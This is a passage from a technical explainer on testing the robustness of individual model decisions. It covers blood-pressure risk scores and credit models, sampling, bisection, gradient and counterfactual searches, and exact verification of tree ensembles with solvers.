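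Average systolic pressure fell by only 1.2 mmHg, but 5.58% of the participants changed category. Most of them had started close to the threshold. Of the people whose first reading was less than 5 mmHg above the threshold, 46.28% fell below it on the later readings, compared with only 0.40% of those who started at least 20 mmHg above it. This supports the basic idea of the vicinity search, although the rule tested was a simple cut-off on blood pressure. In a risk model, how many people changed category would also depend on the weight given to blood pressure.

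More participants moved down a category (4.65%) than up (0.94%). First readings tend to be high, and averaging two readings removes some of the extremes. If A's 145 mmHg was a first reading, centring the neighbourhood on 145 probably overstates the chance that A qualifies for treatment.

Mamun and colleagues convert the standard deviation of one person's readings into a repeatability coefficient:

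repeatability coefficient = 1.96 × √2 × standard deviation

Two readings of the same person should differ by more than the repeatability coefficient only about 5% of the time. For the clinic's assumed standard deviation of 8 mmHg, the coefficient is 22 mmHg.

Blood pressure readings from a single visit miss the variation between days. *The case for home monitoring in hypertension* describes a research study in which 85 people had readings two weeks apart with no change in treatment, and some of the differences were as large as 30 mmHg. The clinic is estimating risk over ten years, so differences between weeks are more relevant than differences between minutes. But 30 mmHg is an extreme value, so the typical spread of the differences is a better basis for the neighbourhood.

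Data-entry errors are harder to quantify. *Beware the Little Foxes that Spoil the Vines* added artificial mistakes to American patient records, and more mistakes always made the models less accurate. The researchers chose the error rates themselves because the true rate in clinical data is often impossible to determine. A clinic can estimate its own rate by comparing a sample of records with the original documents.

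A plausible typing mistake can change a blood pressure reading by a large amount. Swapping two digits turns 154 into 145, and patient A would qualify for treatment at 154 mmHg. For mistakes like this, the neighbourhood should be a short list of likely alternatives, each with its own probability.

Limits for rounding errors are easier to set, because they follow from the rounding rule. If staff round blood pressures to the nearest 10 mmHg, a recorded 150 can stand for anything from 145 to 155. At age 60 the clinic's threshold is 150.1 mmHg, so the recorded value doesn't qualify for treatment but nearly half of the possible true values do.

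Coding rules can produce bigger shifts. *Large-scale genome-wide interaction analyses on multiple cardiometabolic risk factors* adds 10 mmHg to the blood pressure of people taking medicine for it and divides the LDL of statin users by 0.7, which turns 2.8 mmol/L into 4.0. If a hospital entered adjusted values into a model trained on unadjusted ones, the predicted risk of many patients would fall on the wrong side of a threshold.

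The choice of which readings to average can also change a patient's recorded blood pressure. *Variation in Blood Pressure Classification Using 7 Blood Pressure Estimation Protocols*, a study of adults in Taiwan, found that seven ways of estimating pressure gave conflicting categories for 31.6% of participants under European definitions and 26.2% under American ones. A clinic doesn't need to include this source of variation if it knows that it uses the same averaging rule as the model's developers.

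The last source is real change between the prediction and when the decision takes effect. Virgolin and Fracaros study advice to people with an unfavourable decision, such as "save another $1,000 and the bank will approve your loan", and ask whether it would still work if circumstances changed in the meantime. To test this, they wrote down how far each input in five well-known data sets might plausibly change.

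| Data set | Inputs | Inputs allowed to vary | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit risk | 20 | 6 | Savings: 10% lower to 10% higher |
| Income | 12 | 8 | Marital status: any listed category |
| House prices | 13 | 11 | Crime rate: 1% lower to 5% higher |
| Factory productivity | 12 | 7 | Overtime: 3 days less to 3 days more |
| Reoffending | 10 | 5 | Age: unchanged to 2 years older |

The age limit allows for court delays. An input such as age can be known exactly today and still change before the decision takes effect, though age can only increase.

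In total, 37 of the 67 inputs could vary. Virgolin and Fracaros based the limits on published descriptions of the data. They acknowledge that the limits are subjective and that experts in each field would set better ones. The limits are useful for comparing search methods on the same task, but a lender would need to set its own.

### When the decision should change

Some small changes should alter the decision. Doctors commonly diagnose diabetes when HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar over the past two or three months, reaches 6.5%. A program that applies this rule should give different answers at 6.4% and 6.5%.

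Chowdhury (2021), in *Novel Examination of Interpretable Surrogates and Adversarial Robustness in Machine Learning*, looks for a way to tell when such a change is justified. Using the same radius everywhere can force wrong answers. If the diabetes program had to give the same answer to any two patients within 0.2 percentage points of each other, it would be wrong about either a patient at 6.4% or one at 6.6%. Chowdhury proves that the most accurate classifier is also the best under a robustness requirement only if cases with different correct answers are far enough apart for the chosen radius. *On the (Un-)Avoidability of Adversarial Examples* (2021), from the same research group, concludes that the radius should adapt to the data around each case.

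This works less well for risk scores. Two people with the same age and blood pressure can have different outcomes, so no distance separates the people who will have a heart attack from those who won't. Blood-pressure monitors also don't become more accurate near a threshold, and a neighbourhood that shrank there would miss patients like A, whom the check is meant to find. For a single decision, it makes more sense to base the neighbourhood on the likely errors in the inputs and then judge whether each change in the decision is justified.

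The distinction also affects what stability implies about accuracy. *A general framework for defining and optimizing robustness* (2020) calls a set of changes label-preserving if they rarely alter the correct answer. Suppose a model is right in 85% of cases, the changes alter its decision in 4%, and they alter the correct answer in 3%. Its accuracy on the changed inputs is then at least 85 − 4 − 3 = 78%. Researchers usually assume that the changes never alter the correct answer, but near a diagnostic cut-off they sometimes do.

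A harder case is a model that uses a diagnosis as an input, as PREVENT does with diabetes. Suppose the clinic's formula added 0.6 to the log-odds for anyone with diabetes, and patient B had an HbA1c of 6.4%, just below the diagnostic threshold. A result of 6.5% would raise B's risk score from 6.3% to 10.9%, as much as an extra 30 mmHg of blood pressure would. B looked safe in the earlier check only because that check varied just blood pressure.

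The diagnostic rule justifies recording B as diabetic at 6.5%, but B's actual risk of heart disease is unlikely to jump that much when HbA1c rises by a tenth of a percentage point. The predicted risk jumps because the model receives a yes or no instead of the measurement. Its developers could try using HbA1c as a number and compare how often people just below and just above 6.5% develop heart disease.

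Crossings therefore call for different responses:

| Change that alters the decision | Is it justified? | Response |
|---|---|---|
| A's pressure rises from 145 to 151 mmHg and the score from 9.1% to 10.2% | Yes: the risk is slightly higher, and any threshold separates similar people | Repeat the reading |
| HbA1c rises from 6.4% to 6.5% in a program that diagnoses diabetes | Yes, by definition | Repeat the test |
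| The same rise moves B's heart-disease score from 6.3% to 10.9% | By the diagnostic rule, but probably not by the risk | Repeat the test and review how the model uses diabetes |
| Higher blood pressure moves a patient from treatment to no treatment | No, unless there is a medical explanation | Examine the model |
| Diastolic pressure rises above systolic | The input is impossible | Discard the crossing |

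A prediction can be worth flagging even when the model is right to change its decision between two nearby inputs. The model should give different answers at 145 and 151 mmHg, but the clinic doesn't know which of the two is closer to A's true pressure.

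## How a search finds a nearby crossing

Once a clinic has decided which changes count as small, it needs a way to search them for a crossing. Trying every change is rarely possible, so practical searches test a small selection. For a model with 12 inputs, testing just the recorded value, the lower limit and the upper limit of each takes 3¹², or 531,441, combinations, and still leaves out every value in between.

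The cost of a search depends mostly on the number of model calls, meaning how many times it runs the model on an input. A clinic with its own logistic regression can make millions of calls for almost nothing, but a lender that pays an outside firm for each score may be able to afford only a few dozen. Any crossing a search finds is certain, because the model has already given the other decision on that input, but a search that finds none may have missed one among the inputs it didn't try.

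### One input at a time

The simplest search needs only the case, the limits of its neighbourhood and a model to run. It changes one input at a time and keeps the others at their recorded values. For a numerical input, it runs the model once at the upper limit and once at the lower limit, so twelve numerical inputs take 24 runs. For an input with categories, such as smoking, it tries each of the other categories. The result is easy to explain to a doctor or an applicant because it consists of one input and a value that would have changed the decision.

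Testing only the limits works if the score always rises or always falls as the input increases. If the score rises and then falls, a crossing can lie between the recorded value and the limit, so the search has to try intermediate values too.

A more serious problem is that some decisions change only when two inputs move together. Patient A's changes with an extra 5 mmHg and an extra two years, but a search that changes one input at a time would report no crossing within those limits. Widening the range would reveal a crossing for A, but not for applicant E. E's income and savings were both below the lender's minimums, so no increase in income alone could get E accepted.

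*Auditing and Debugging Deep Learning Models via Decision Boundaries* (Yousefzadeh, 2020) uses 10,459 credit records from a competition run by FICO, an American credit-scoring company. A neural network with 20 inputs classified the first person in the data as a bad risk, and no change to any single input could reverse that classification. Changing two inputs together could reverse it for 29 of the 190 possible pairs. One such change combined a perfect repayment record with more than six months since the last credit inquiry.

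Testing pairs of inputs is practical for small models. Twelve inputs form 66 pairs, and testing four combinations of limits for each pair takes 264 calls. Testing triples takes another 1,760. If three or more inputs have to change together, another kind of search usually takes fewer calls.

### Random sampling

A random search changes all the inputs at once. Scher and Trügler use this method to estimate the flip probability. They draw errors from the assumed distribution and calculate the share that change the decision. Each draw takes one model call.

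The estimate's typical error is √(p(1 − p)/N), where p is the flip probability and N is the number of draws. Patient A's flip probability is 26%, so 100 draws typically give an estimate off by about 4 percentage points, and 10,000 draws reduce that to 0.4. Han and colleagues found that image classifiers needed about 10,000 draws per image before the estimate settled. They call sampling inefficient for data with many inputs, but note that its error shrinks at the same rate regardless of the number of inputs. A clinic's model with a dozen inputs therefore can't be expected to need fewer draws than an image classifier, though each call to it takes less computation.

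Sampling requires no knowledge of how the model works, and it handles stepped boundaries as well as smooth ones, but it can miss rare crossings. Patient B's flip probability is 0.08%, so 10,000 draws should produce about eight crossings, but 100 draws would produce none about 92% of the time. For a case even farther from the boundary, every draw gets the same decision, and the result doesn't show how far away the boundary is or in which direction.

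### Growing Spheres

Growing Spheres also draws random points, but it works outwards from the case to find a crossing close to it. Laugel, Lesot and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Classification for Comparison-based Interpretability in Machine Learning*, designed it to explain decisions to people who know nothing about the model or its training data. The user must know what the inputs mean, put them on a common scale, and be able to call the model at will. The procedure then runs as follows:

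1. Draw a fixed number of random points from a small ball around the case and run the model on each.
2. If any of the points is a crossing, halve the ball's radius and draw again. Continue until a whole round produces no crossing.
3. Draw the same number of points from a thin shell just outside the ball. If none is a crossing, move out to the next shell, and continue until one appears.
4. Keep the crossing that is closest to the case.
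5. Undo unneeded changes. Return the input that changed least to its original value and run the model again. If the decision is still different from the original, do the same with the next smallest change. Stop when undoing a change brings the original decision back, and keep that change.

The version of the method in *Comparison-based Inverse Classification for Interpretability in Machine Learning* (Laugel, Lesot and colleagues, 2018) is better to implement than the 2017 pseudocode, which skips the first shell because it moves outwards once before drawing any points.

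For Patient A, one unit of distance is 8 mmHg of pressure or two years of age, and the nearest crossing is 0.54 units away. The search starts with a ball of radius 0.1, then moves outward in shells 0.1 thick, drawing 100 points per round. There are no crossings in the ball or in the first four shells, which reach out to 0.5. In the next shell, about one point in 20 is a crossing. The closest one drawn might be a patient aged 60.6 with a pressure of 148.8 mmHg, whose score is 10.03%. The search has used 600 calls so far.

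The last step tries to simplify the result by undoing the smaller change first. Age changed by 0.3 units and pressure by 0.475, so the procedure restores the age to 60. At that age and 148.8 mmHg, the score is 9.8%, which brings back the original decision. The procedure therefore stops and reports both changes.

The procedure could have given a better explanation. Laugel and colleagues score a crossing by adding its distance to a penalty for each input that changed, with lower scores being better. They set the penalty to 1 in their experiments. The reported crossing scores 0.56 + 2, or 2.56. Raising only the pressure, by 5.1 mmHg, would score 0.64 + 1, or 1.64. The procedure missed this crossing because it minimises distance first, which leaves a point barely over the boundary, with little room to undo either change. Laugel and colleagues describe the method as a heuristic that approximates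 the best answer.

The search can remove many changes that don't affect the decision. One test used a random forest that predicted, from 58 facts about an online news article, whether readers would share it more than 1,400 times. Across 11,893 test articles, the final crossing changed at most 17 facts, and for 80% of the articles it changed nine or fewer.

Growing Spheres can require many calls to the model. Laugel and colleagues drew 10,000 points per round and made each shell 0.001 thick, so finding a crossing at a distance of 0.1 would take about 100 rounds, or a million calls. Thicker shells reduce the number of calls but locate the nearest crossing less precisely. The loop also has no built-in limit, so it will run forever if the model gives everyone the same decision. In a robustness check, the search can sensibly stop at the edge of the neighbourhood.

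The number of inputs matters more than in ordinary sampling, because few random directions point towards the nearest part of the boundary. If the boundary is flat and there are 12 inputs, the shell must be 1.17 times as far out as the nearest crossing before one point in 10,000 lies across the boundary. With the 784 pixels of a handwritten digit, which Laugel and colleagues also tried, it must be about 7.5 times as far out. The method therefore finds reasonable distances for a loan application but much too long ones for an image. The points it generates can also be unrealistic, so the search still needs the rules against impossible combinations.

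### Bisection

When a search already has one input with each decision, it can locate the boundary between them with few model calls. It runs the model at the midpoint of the line joining the two inputs, keeps the half whose ends have different decisions, and repeats. Each halving takes one call, so ten calls narrow the boundary's location to 1/1024 of the original line.

For patient A, start with the recorded 145 mmHg and a pressure of 165 mmHg, at which the score is 13.0%.

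| Halving | Pressure tested (mmHg) | Risk score | Boundary lies between (mmHg) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 155 | 10.9% | 145 and 155 |
| 2 | 150 | 9.98% | 150 and 155 |
| 3 | 152.5 | 10.4% | 150 and 152.5 |
| 4 | 151.25 | 10.2% | 150 and 151.25 |
| 5 | 150.625 | 10.1% | 150 and 150.625 |

Five more halvings place the boundary between 150.14 and 150.16 mmHg, which is far more precise than any blood-pressure monitor can measure. Bisection uses only the decisions, so it works equally well on a tree ensemble whose score changes in steps.

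The starting point with the other decision can come from random sampling, from the far end of an input's range, or from a past case. The choice affects the answer, because bisection measures the distance along one line. If the clinic drew the line from patient A to a treated patient aged 70 with a pressure of 150 mmHg, the boundary would lie 0.86 units away instead of 0.54. If the decision changes several times along the line, bisection finds one of the changes, which may not be the nearest.

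A crossing can also lie outside any sensible range. Yousefzadeh trained another network to predict whether credit-card customers would miss their next payment. For one customer, who owed $3,913, reducing the current bill would change the prediction only at minus $2,310,000. A search restricted to plausible bills would have found no crossing, so the decision would have seemed stable with respect to that input. The wider search exposed a fault in the model, which would classify the customer as likely to default even with a bill of zero.

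### Gradients and linear approximations

If the score changes smoothly, its slope for each input shows which way to search. The gradient is the list of these slopes at one point, and neural-network software can calculate it directly. If a model gives scores but no gradients, the user can estimate the slopes by changing each input slightly, one at a time, which takes one extra call per input.

The quickest method assumes that the slopes stay the same all the way to the boundary. Patient B's risk score is 6.3% and rises by 0.118 percentage points for each extra mmHg. At that rate, B would reach the 10% threshold after an increase of 31.4 mmHg. The true distance is 25.1 mmHg, because the score climbs faster as pressure increases. For patient A, who is much closer to the threshold, the same calculation gives 5.4 mmHg, and the true distance is 5.1 mmHg.

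Repeating the step corrects most of the error. At B's estimated crossing, 156.4 mmHg, the score is 11.2% and the slope is 0.199 points per mmHg. A second step moves the estimate back to 150.4 mmHg, close to the true boundary at 150.1. Using log-odds instead of the risk score would have given the exact answer in one step, because the invented model is linear in its log-odds.

Han and colleagues use the same approximation to estimate the flip probability without sampling. They take the formula for linear models and replace the coefficients with the gradient at the case. This takes one run of the model and one gradient, instead of the thousands of runs needed for sampling. With more than two possible decisions, adding up the probabilities of crossing each boundary would count some errors twice, so the full method uses a normal distribution in several dimensions to correct for the overlap.

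The estimate is exact for linear models. For boundaries described by quadratic formulas, Han and colleagues prove that the possible error grows with the size of the input errors and with the curvature. They also developed a second estimator whose linear approximation remains accurate over larger changes. Yousefzadeh calls first-order estimates of boundary distance unreliable for non-linear models. The two positions are compatible if the errors are small and the boundary is nearly flat at that scale. The user can test the approximation in any particular case by running the model once on an input just beyond the predicted crossing.

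Yousefzadeh's own method keeps searching until it reaches the boundary. A flip point is an input exactly on the decision boundary, and the closest flip point solves this problem:

minimise the distance between x′ and x, subject to score(x′) = threshold

A general optimisation program starts from a trial input and adjusts it repeatedly, reducing its distance from the original input while bringing the score to the threshold. The user can hold some inputs fixed or require whole numbers. For the first person in the FICO data, the closest flip point changed five inputs, including the share of available credit in use, which fell from 33 to 19.4. When the number of accounts and certain other inputs had to be whole numbers, that share had to fall to 8.5, so rounding the first answer would have understated the change required.

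Each of these calculations took a few milliseconds on a 2017 laptop. But such programs stop at a local minimum, a boundary point that is closer to the input than the boundary points around it, even if another part of the boundary is closer still. Yousefzadeh ran several programs and found that they almost always agreed. Their agreement makes a much closer crossing less likely, but only exact solvers can rule one out.

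Gradients can't guide the search in decision trees, random forests and boosted trees. These models' scores are flat between steps, so the gradient there is zero and a linear approximation would put the boundary infinitely far away.

Another approach fits a line to the boundary near the case. *ABLE* (Khadka, Lei and colleagues, 2025) starts with random points near the case and applies an adversarial attack to each one. An adversarial attack is an algorithm that looks for the smallest change that alters a model's classification. The first attack moves the point just over the boundary, and a second attack moves it from there just back across. This produces a pair of inputs close to the boundary, one on each side. A logistic regression fitted to many such pairs approximates that part of the boundary.

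The method avoids a problem with LIME, a popular technique that explains a decision by fitting a simple model to random points around the case. When the case is far from the boundary, all the random points may get the same decision, so they don't show where the boundary is. Khadka and colleagues compared the methods on 18 neural networks trained on six tabular data sets, and theirs matched the network's local behaviour best for 16 of the networks. They did not test it on tree ensembles or as a way of measuring distance to the boundary. It also takes more computation than finding a single flip point, because every pair requires two attacks.

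### Groups of missing inputs

Sometimes the likely problem is missing information, such as a late laboratory result or an employment history that an applicant leaves out. *Counterfactual Fragility Certificates* (Cenacchi, Cao and Yang, 2026) searches for the smallest set of missing facts that would change a decision. The method needs no access to the model beyond the ability to call it, but the user must divide the inputs into groups that could go missing together and supply a neutral value, taken from the training data, to replace each missing input.

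The default search first removes each group on its own, records how much the model's support for its decision drops, and ranks the groups by that drop. Then it removes the top group, the top two, the top three and so on, until the decision changes or it reaches a set limit, normally ten groups. With 20 groups this takes 31 calls, including the original prediction. Further calls test partial failures, in which the values move only part of the way towards neutral.

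This kind of search is called greedy because it follows the ranking without updating it. It can miss two groups that have little effect separately but change the decision together. An exhaustive search tests each group alone, then every pair, then every triple, and stops at the first combination that changes the decision. With 20 groups, it needs at most 210 calls to check all single groups and pairs, but up to 616,665 to check every combination of up to ten.

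As a compromise, beam search keeps a fixed number of the most damaging combinations at each size and extends each of them by one more group. If it kept five at a time, it would need at most about 1,000 calls for the same 20 groups and limit of ten.

Cenacchi and colleagues compared the greedy and exhaustive searches on 2,048 cases from seven public data sets. On average across the data sets, the greedy search found the correct minimum number of groups 86.9% of the time and overestimated it 9.2% of the time. These figures should add up to 100%, since a greedy search can't find a smaller set than the exhaustive one, and the paper doesn't explain the missing 3.9%. In 2.9% of cases, the greedy search missed a pair that would have changed the decision. On larger problems, beam search found a smaller set than the greedy search 6.1% of the time. Every overestimate makes a decision look more robust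 than it is, so for small models the exhaustive search over single groups and pairs is worth the extra calls.

The result also depends on the groups and the neutral values. If a hospital's model uses both total cholesterol and LDL, removing one may have little effect because the other contains much of the same information. Both usually come from the same blood sample and would go missing together, so putting them in one group gives a more realistic result. The certificate in the paper's title records what happened under the chosen settings, and Cenacchi and colleagues state that it guarantees nothing about other kinds of failure.

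### Past cases

The last search looks for a similar person who has already received the other decision, so it needs no changes to the input and no extra model calls. Gupta, Henzinger and colleagues built a monitor that does this while a model is in use, described in *Monitoring Robustness and Individual Fairness* (2025).

The monitor stores every input and decision. When a new case arrives, it finds all earlier cases within a set distance and raises an alarm if any of them had a different decision. It also lists those cases so that a person can examine them. Gupta and colleagues call the property it checks runtime robustness. For a model with yes-or-no decisions, a sequence of cases x₁, x₂, …, xₙ is runtime robust if

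d(xᵢ, xⱼ) ≤ ε implies f(xᵢ) = f(xⱼ), for every pair i and j

where d is the distance between two cases and ε is the largest distance that counts as similar. A single conflicting pair makes the whole sequence fail, and later cases can't repair it. The property is weaker than the worst-case test applied to every possible input, since a crossing counts only if a real person happens to have those values.

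Gupta and colleagues tested the monitor on three tabular data sets, each with two neural networks from earlier research. They counted two people as similar if no input differed by more than 0.16. The times are for the simplest method, which compares each new case with every earlier one.

| Data set | Cases | Inputs | Cases that raised an alarm, by network | Time per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German credit | 1,000 | 31 | 0% and 2.9% | 0.31 ms |
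| Adult income | 48,800 | 15 | 0.1% and 23.2% | 0.69 ms |
| COMPAS (reoffending) | 6,200 | 18 | 1.8% and 55.4% | 0.31 ms |

Even after the two COMPAS networks were trained to treat similar people alike, one still raised alarms in 0.2% of cases and the other in 40.6%. Because these rates differ so much, a court or lender would have to test the distance limit on its own model before relying on the alarms.

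Speed is unlikely to be a problem for tabular data. The simplest method ran on ordinary laptops and was as fast as or faster than the alternatives in nearly every test at these sizes. Its running time grows with the number of stored cases, so Gupta and colleagues also developed indexed searches and tested them on up to 10.5 million records.

The main weakness is that the first applicants have no earlier cases to compare with, and someone with an unusual combination of facts may never have any. The monitor also can detect a conflict only when the second person applies, which may be months after the first person's decision. If the lender has changed its model or threshold in that time, two similar people may get different results for that reason alone, so the comparison should use only decisions made under the same model and threshold.

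### Choosing a method

The choice depends mainly on the shape of the boundary and on how much access the user has to the model. The call counts below assume 12 inputs unless the table gives another number.

| Model and access | Suitable search | Model calls for one case |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression with known coefficients | Calculate the distance from the formula | 1 |
| Neural network with gradients | Linear approximation, then the closest flip point | 1 and a gradient, then several more of each |
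| Tree ensemble that the user can call freely | Random sampling, then bisection | About 10,000, then 10 |
| Any numerical model, when the user wants a close crossing and calls are cheap | Growing Spheres | Tens of thousands to millions |
| Outside firm's model with a charge for each call | One input at a time, then pairs | 24, then up to 264 |
| Any model whose inputs may arrive late or incomplete | Removal of groups | 31 for a greedy search of 20 groups |
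| No access except a log of past decisions | Comparison with past cases | 0 |

Combining methods often works better than using one alone. Suppose an insurer has a random forest and wants to check a rejected application. It can estimate the flip probability from ten thousand random draws. If any of them change the decision, the insurer can take the closest one and bisect the line between it and the original application. This adds only ten model calls and gives a boundary point at least as close as that draw. The insurer can then change the point's inputs back one at a time to find which changes are necessary for the new decision. If no draw changes the decision, the insurer can instead bisect the line between the application and a similar past applicant who was accepted.

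## What it proves when no crossing is found

If none of the insurer's ten thousand random changes reverses the rejection, that doesn't prove worst-case robustness. The search may have missed a crossing, and a single crossing would disprove it.

Boundary distance has the same asymmetry. A crossing 6 mmHg from the recorded value shows that the boundary is at most 6 mmHg away, but another crossing might be closer. In *Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2019) therefore separate attacks from verification. Attacks find crossings, which give an upper limit on the distance, while verification gives the exact distance or a lower limit. If the applicant objects, the insurer needs the assurance that no crossing exists within the lower limit.

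### What random draws support

Random draws can't give that assurance, but they do limit the flip probability. If the flip probability is p, one draw keeps the original decision with probability 1 − p, and n independent draws all keep it with probability (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small p the logarithm of 1 − p is about −p, so the bound is close to 3/n.

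| Draws, all with the original decision | 95% upper bound on the flip probability |
|---|---|
| 59 | 5% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% |

The bound doesn't depend on the type of model or the number of inputs. For patient B, whose flip probability is 0.08%, 300 draws produce no crossing 79% of the time, and when that happens the clinic can state that the flip probability is below 1%. A similar calculation works if a few draws cross, and one crossing in 300 gives an upper bound of about 1.6%.

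The 95% describes how often the method works, so an insurer with many applicants will see it fail for some of them. If 10,000 applicants each had a flip probability of exactly 1%, about 490 of them would get through 300 draws without a crossing. An insurer that repeats the check with fresh draws until it gets a set with no crossings can't use the formula.

The draws also have to come from the distribution of errors that the insurer cares about. Downing and Bultan, in *Black-Box Multi-Robustness Testing for Neural Networks*, sample only the outer surface of the neighbourhood, because larger changes are more likely to alter the decision. This is a good way to find crossings, but when it finds none, 3/n bounds the share of the surface where the decision changes and does not directly bound the flip probability under ordinary errors.

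### Crossings that random draws miss

A model can have a very low flip probability and still fail the worst-case test. Suppose a model has 20 inputs and its decision changes only if every input is in the upper half of its permitted range. If the draws are uniform over the box, each input is in its upper half with probability 1/2, so all 20 are there with probability (1/2)^20, or about one in a million. Ten thousand draws would miss this region 99% of the time. A 95% chance of hitting it requires about 3.1 million draws.

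Random draws are even less likely to find a crossing in the 12-input version of the clinic's model, where patient B's decision changed only near the worst corner of the box. If the errors are independent and uniform, only about one draw in 700 million crosses the boundary.

Independent measurement errors will practically never produce such a crossing, but an applicant who knows the model can deliberately choose the values at the corner. A search could also test that corner directly in both of these examples. When higher inputs always raise the score, one model call with every input at its upper limit shows whether the score can rise past the threshold within the neighbourhood. Most tree ensembles and neural networks have no known worst corner, so proving that their neighbourhoods contain no crossing requires an exact method.

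### Measuring the distance in a single tree

For one decision tree the proof is easy. Each path through the tree ends in a leaf, and the combinations of input values that reach a leaf form a box. Chen and colleagues measure the distance from the case to the box of every leaf that gives the other decision, and take the smallest. An input already within the box's limits needs no change, while one outside them has to move to the nearest limit. The distance to the box is the largest of these moves, once all inputs are on a common scale.

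Suppose the clinic replaces its formula with a decision tree in which two leaves lead to treatment. One unit of distance is still 8 mmHg or two years.

| Leaf that leads to treatment | Patient A (age 60, 145 mmHg) | Patient B (age 60, 125 mmHg) |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure above 150, age above 55 | 5 mmHg, or 0.63 units | 25 mmHg, or 3.13 units |
| Pressure 130 to 150, age above 66 | 6 years, or 3 units | 5 mmHg and 6 years, or 3 units |
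| Boundary distance | 0.63 units | 3 units |

No combination of errors smaller than 24 mmHg and six years can change B's decision. Reaching the nearest crossing for B requires changing both inputs. The calculation takes time proportional to the size of the tree, so it is practical even for a tree with thousands of leaves.

### Why ensembles are harder

A forest or boosted ensemble adds up the results of one leaf from each tree, and a single patient must be able to reach all of those leaves. Suppose one tree raises the score only when pressure is above 150, and another raises it only when pressure is 140 or less. No patient can trigger both increases. An exact method has to consider which leaves can occur together, and 100 trees with eight leaves each have 8^100 combinations, a number with 91 digits.

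Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2015), in *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, prove that no shortcut is likely to work for every ensemble. Their proof uses 3-SAT, the logic problem of deciding whether all the conditions in a list can hold at once. Each condition requires at least one of three statements to be true or false as specified. They turn each condition into a small tree that adds 1 to the total if the condition holds and otherwise subtracts the number of conditions in the list. With 13 conditions, the total is 13 if they all hold and at most 12 − 13 = −1 if any fails. Finding an input with a positive total therefore solves the logic problem.

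This makes the search NP-complete. No known algorithm solves every problem of this kind in time that grows only as a power of the problem's size, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. According to *Verifiable Boosted Tree Ensembles* (2024), later work extended the result to ensembles whose trees each have a single split.

The result concerns the hardest ensembles, and some are much easier to check. Chen and colleagues show that for K trees with at most n leaves each and d inputs, the time grows no faster than the smaller of n^K and (2Kn)^d. For 100 trees with eight leaves each and only two inputs, the second expression is 1,600², or 2.56 million, which a laptop can manage. With 12 inputs it is about 3 × 10^38, so the bound stops guaranteeing a fast check well before a model reaches the size that lenders and hospitals use.

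### Solvers

Kantchelian and colleagues translate the search into a mixed-integer program, a type of optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. *Faster Repeated Evasion Attacks in Tree Ensembles* (2024) calls theirs still the most frequently used formulation. It works as follows:

1. Give every distinct yes-or-no question in the ensemble a variable that is 1 for yes and 0 for no, and give every leaf a variable that is 1 if the input reaches it.
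2. Require consistent answers. If the pressure is below 140, it must also be below 150.
3. Require exactly one active leaf in each tree, the one to which the answers lead.
4. Require the values of the active leaves to add up to the other decision.
5. Among all the solutions, find the one closest to the original case.

A general-purpose solver then finds the nearest crossing and guarantees that none is closer. It doesn't have to try every combination, because it can rule out large groups at once. The user can choose how distance is measured, for example by the number of inputs changed or the size of the largest single change.

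Users who only need a lower limit on the distance can get one faster. The simplest way is to take, for each tree, the leaf within reach of the neighbourhood that pushes the score furthest towards the opposite decision, and add up the values. If the total leaves the decision unchanged, the neighbourhood contains no crossing. Otherwise the result is inconclusive, because the chosen leaves may be incompatible, as when one requires pressure above 150 and another requires it below 140. Such methods never miss a crossing, but they can raise false alarms. Chen and colleagues reduce these by combining trees in groups and checking which leaves within a group can occur together. The user can stop the calculation at any time and still have a valid limit.

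In one of their examples, an ensemble of 200 trees that classified handwritten digits, the faster method took 12.6 seconds per image and the mixed-integer program took about ten minutes. Tabular models have fewer inputs, but their verification times vary widely. In *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees* (2025), exact verification took between 0.1 and 1,000 seconds, depending mostly on the data set, and the time grew exponentially with the size of the model. Random forests took about ten times as long as boosted trees.

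In *Glitches in Decision Tree Ensemble Models*, Chandra, Gupta and colleagues (2025) used solvers to look for abrupt reversals in a model's output, a related problem that is also NP-complete. Their results give an idea of the current limit. In most cases, they could handle ensembles of up to 1,000 trees, eight questions deep and with hundreds of inputs, within about an hour and a half. That is fast enough to audit a model once but too slow to check every loan application.

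Another option is to train a model that is easy to verify. Calzavara and Prezza (2023), in *Verifiable Learning for Robust Tree Ensembles*, restrict training so that the resulting ensemble can always be checked in polynomial time. On public data sets, the check took seconds on ordinary hardware. The models lost some accuracy on unaltered inputs, but Calzavara and Prezza consider the loss acceptable.

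### Verified forests at Carnegie Mellon

In his Carnegie Mellon doctoral thesis, *Model-Centric Verification of Artificial Intelligence*, Gisolfi (2022) wrote a whole voting forest as a formula in true-or-false logic, including every question, every leaf and the counting of the votes. He then required that the inputs lie in a box around the case and that the forest give a different decision. A logic solver either finds inputs that satisfy the formula, which are a crossing, or proves that no crossing exists in the box. The box can have a different error limit for each input. Repeating the check with larger and smaller boxes gives the boundary distance.

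One test used simulated encounters between two vehicles, with six inputs scaled from 0 to 1. The forests predicted whether the vehicles would collide, and the check allowed every input to change by 0.05. These are the results for forests of 25 trees on 3,000 test cases.

| Maximum depth of the trees | Accuracy | Decisions with no crossing | Time for all 3,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 82.8% | 78.5% | 4 seconds |
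| 10 | 89.0% | 58.8% | 2 minutes |
| 15 | 92.1% | 36.2% | 19 minutes |
| 20 | 94.7% | 31.3% | 33 minutes |

The deeper forests were more accurate, but fewer of their decisions passed. Gisolfi's explanation is that an input goes through more questions in a deep tree, and each one is another chance for a small change to send it down a different path.

He also checked a model that screens vehicles for dangerous radioactive material at American ports of entry. It had over 300 inputs, and the test data contained more than 100,000 samples. Checking each sample at ten box sizes meant over a million checks, which 88 processors completed in two hours and 28 minutes. So exact verification can be practical for a real model with tabular inputs.

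Very few decisions passed unless the box was tiny. Gisolfi measured changes to each input in standard deviations of that input across the data. When every input could move by 0.0022 standard deviations, 95% of decisions had no crossing, compared with 36% at 0.0046 and 6% at 0.1. These boxes let over 300 inputs move at once in any combination, including the worst one, so the figures don't measure how often ordinary sensor errors would change a decision. At 0.1, an operator who flagged every decision that failed this worst-case test would flag almost all of them.

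### Converting a forest into a circuit

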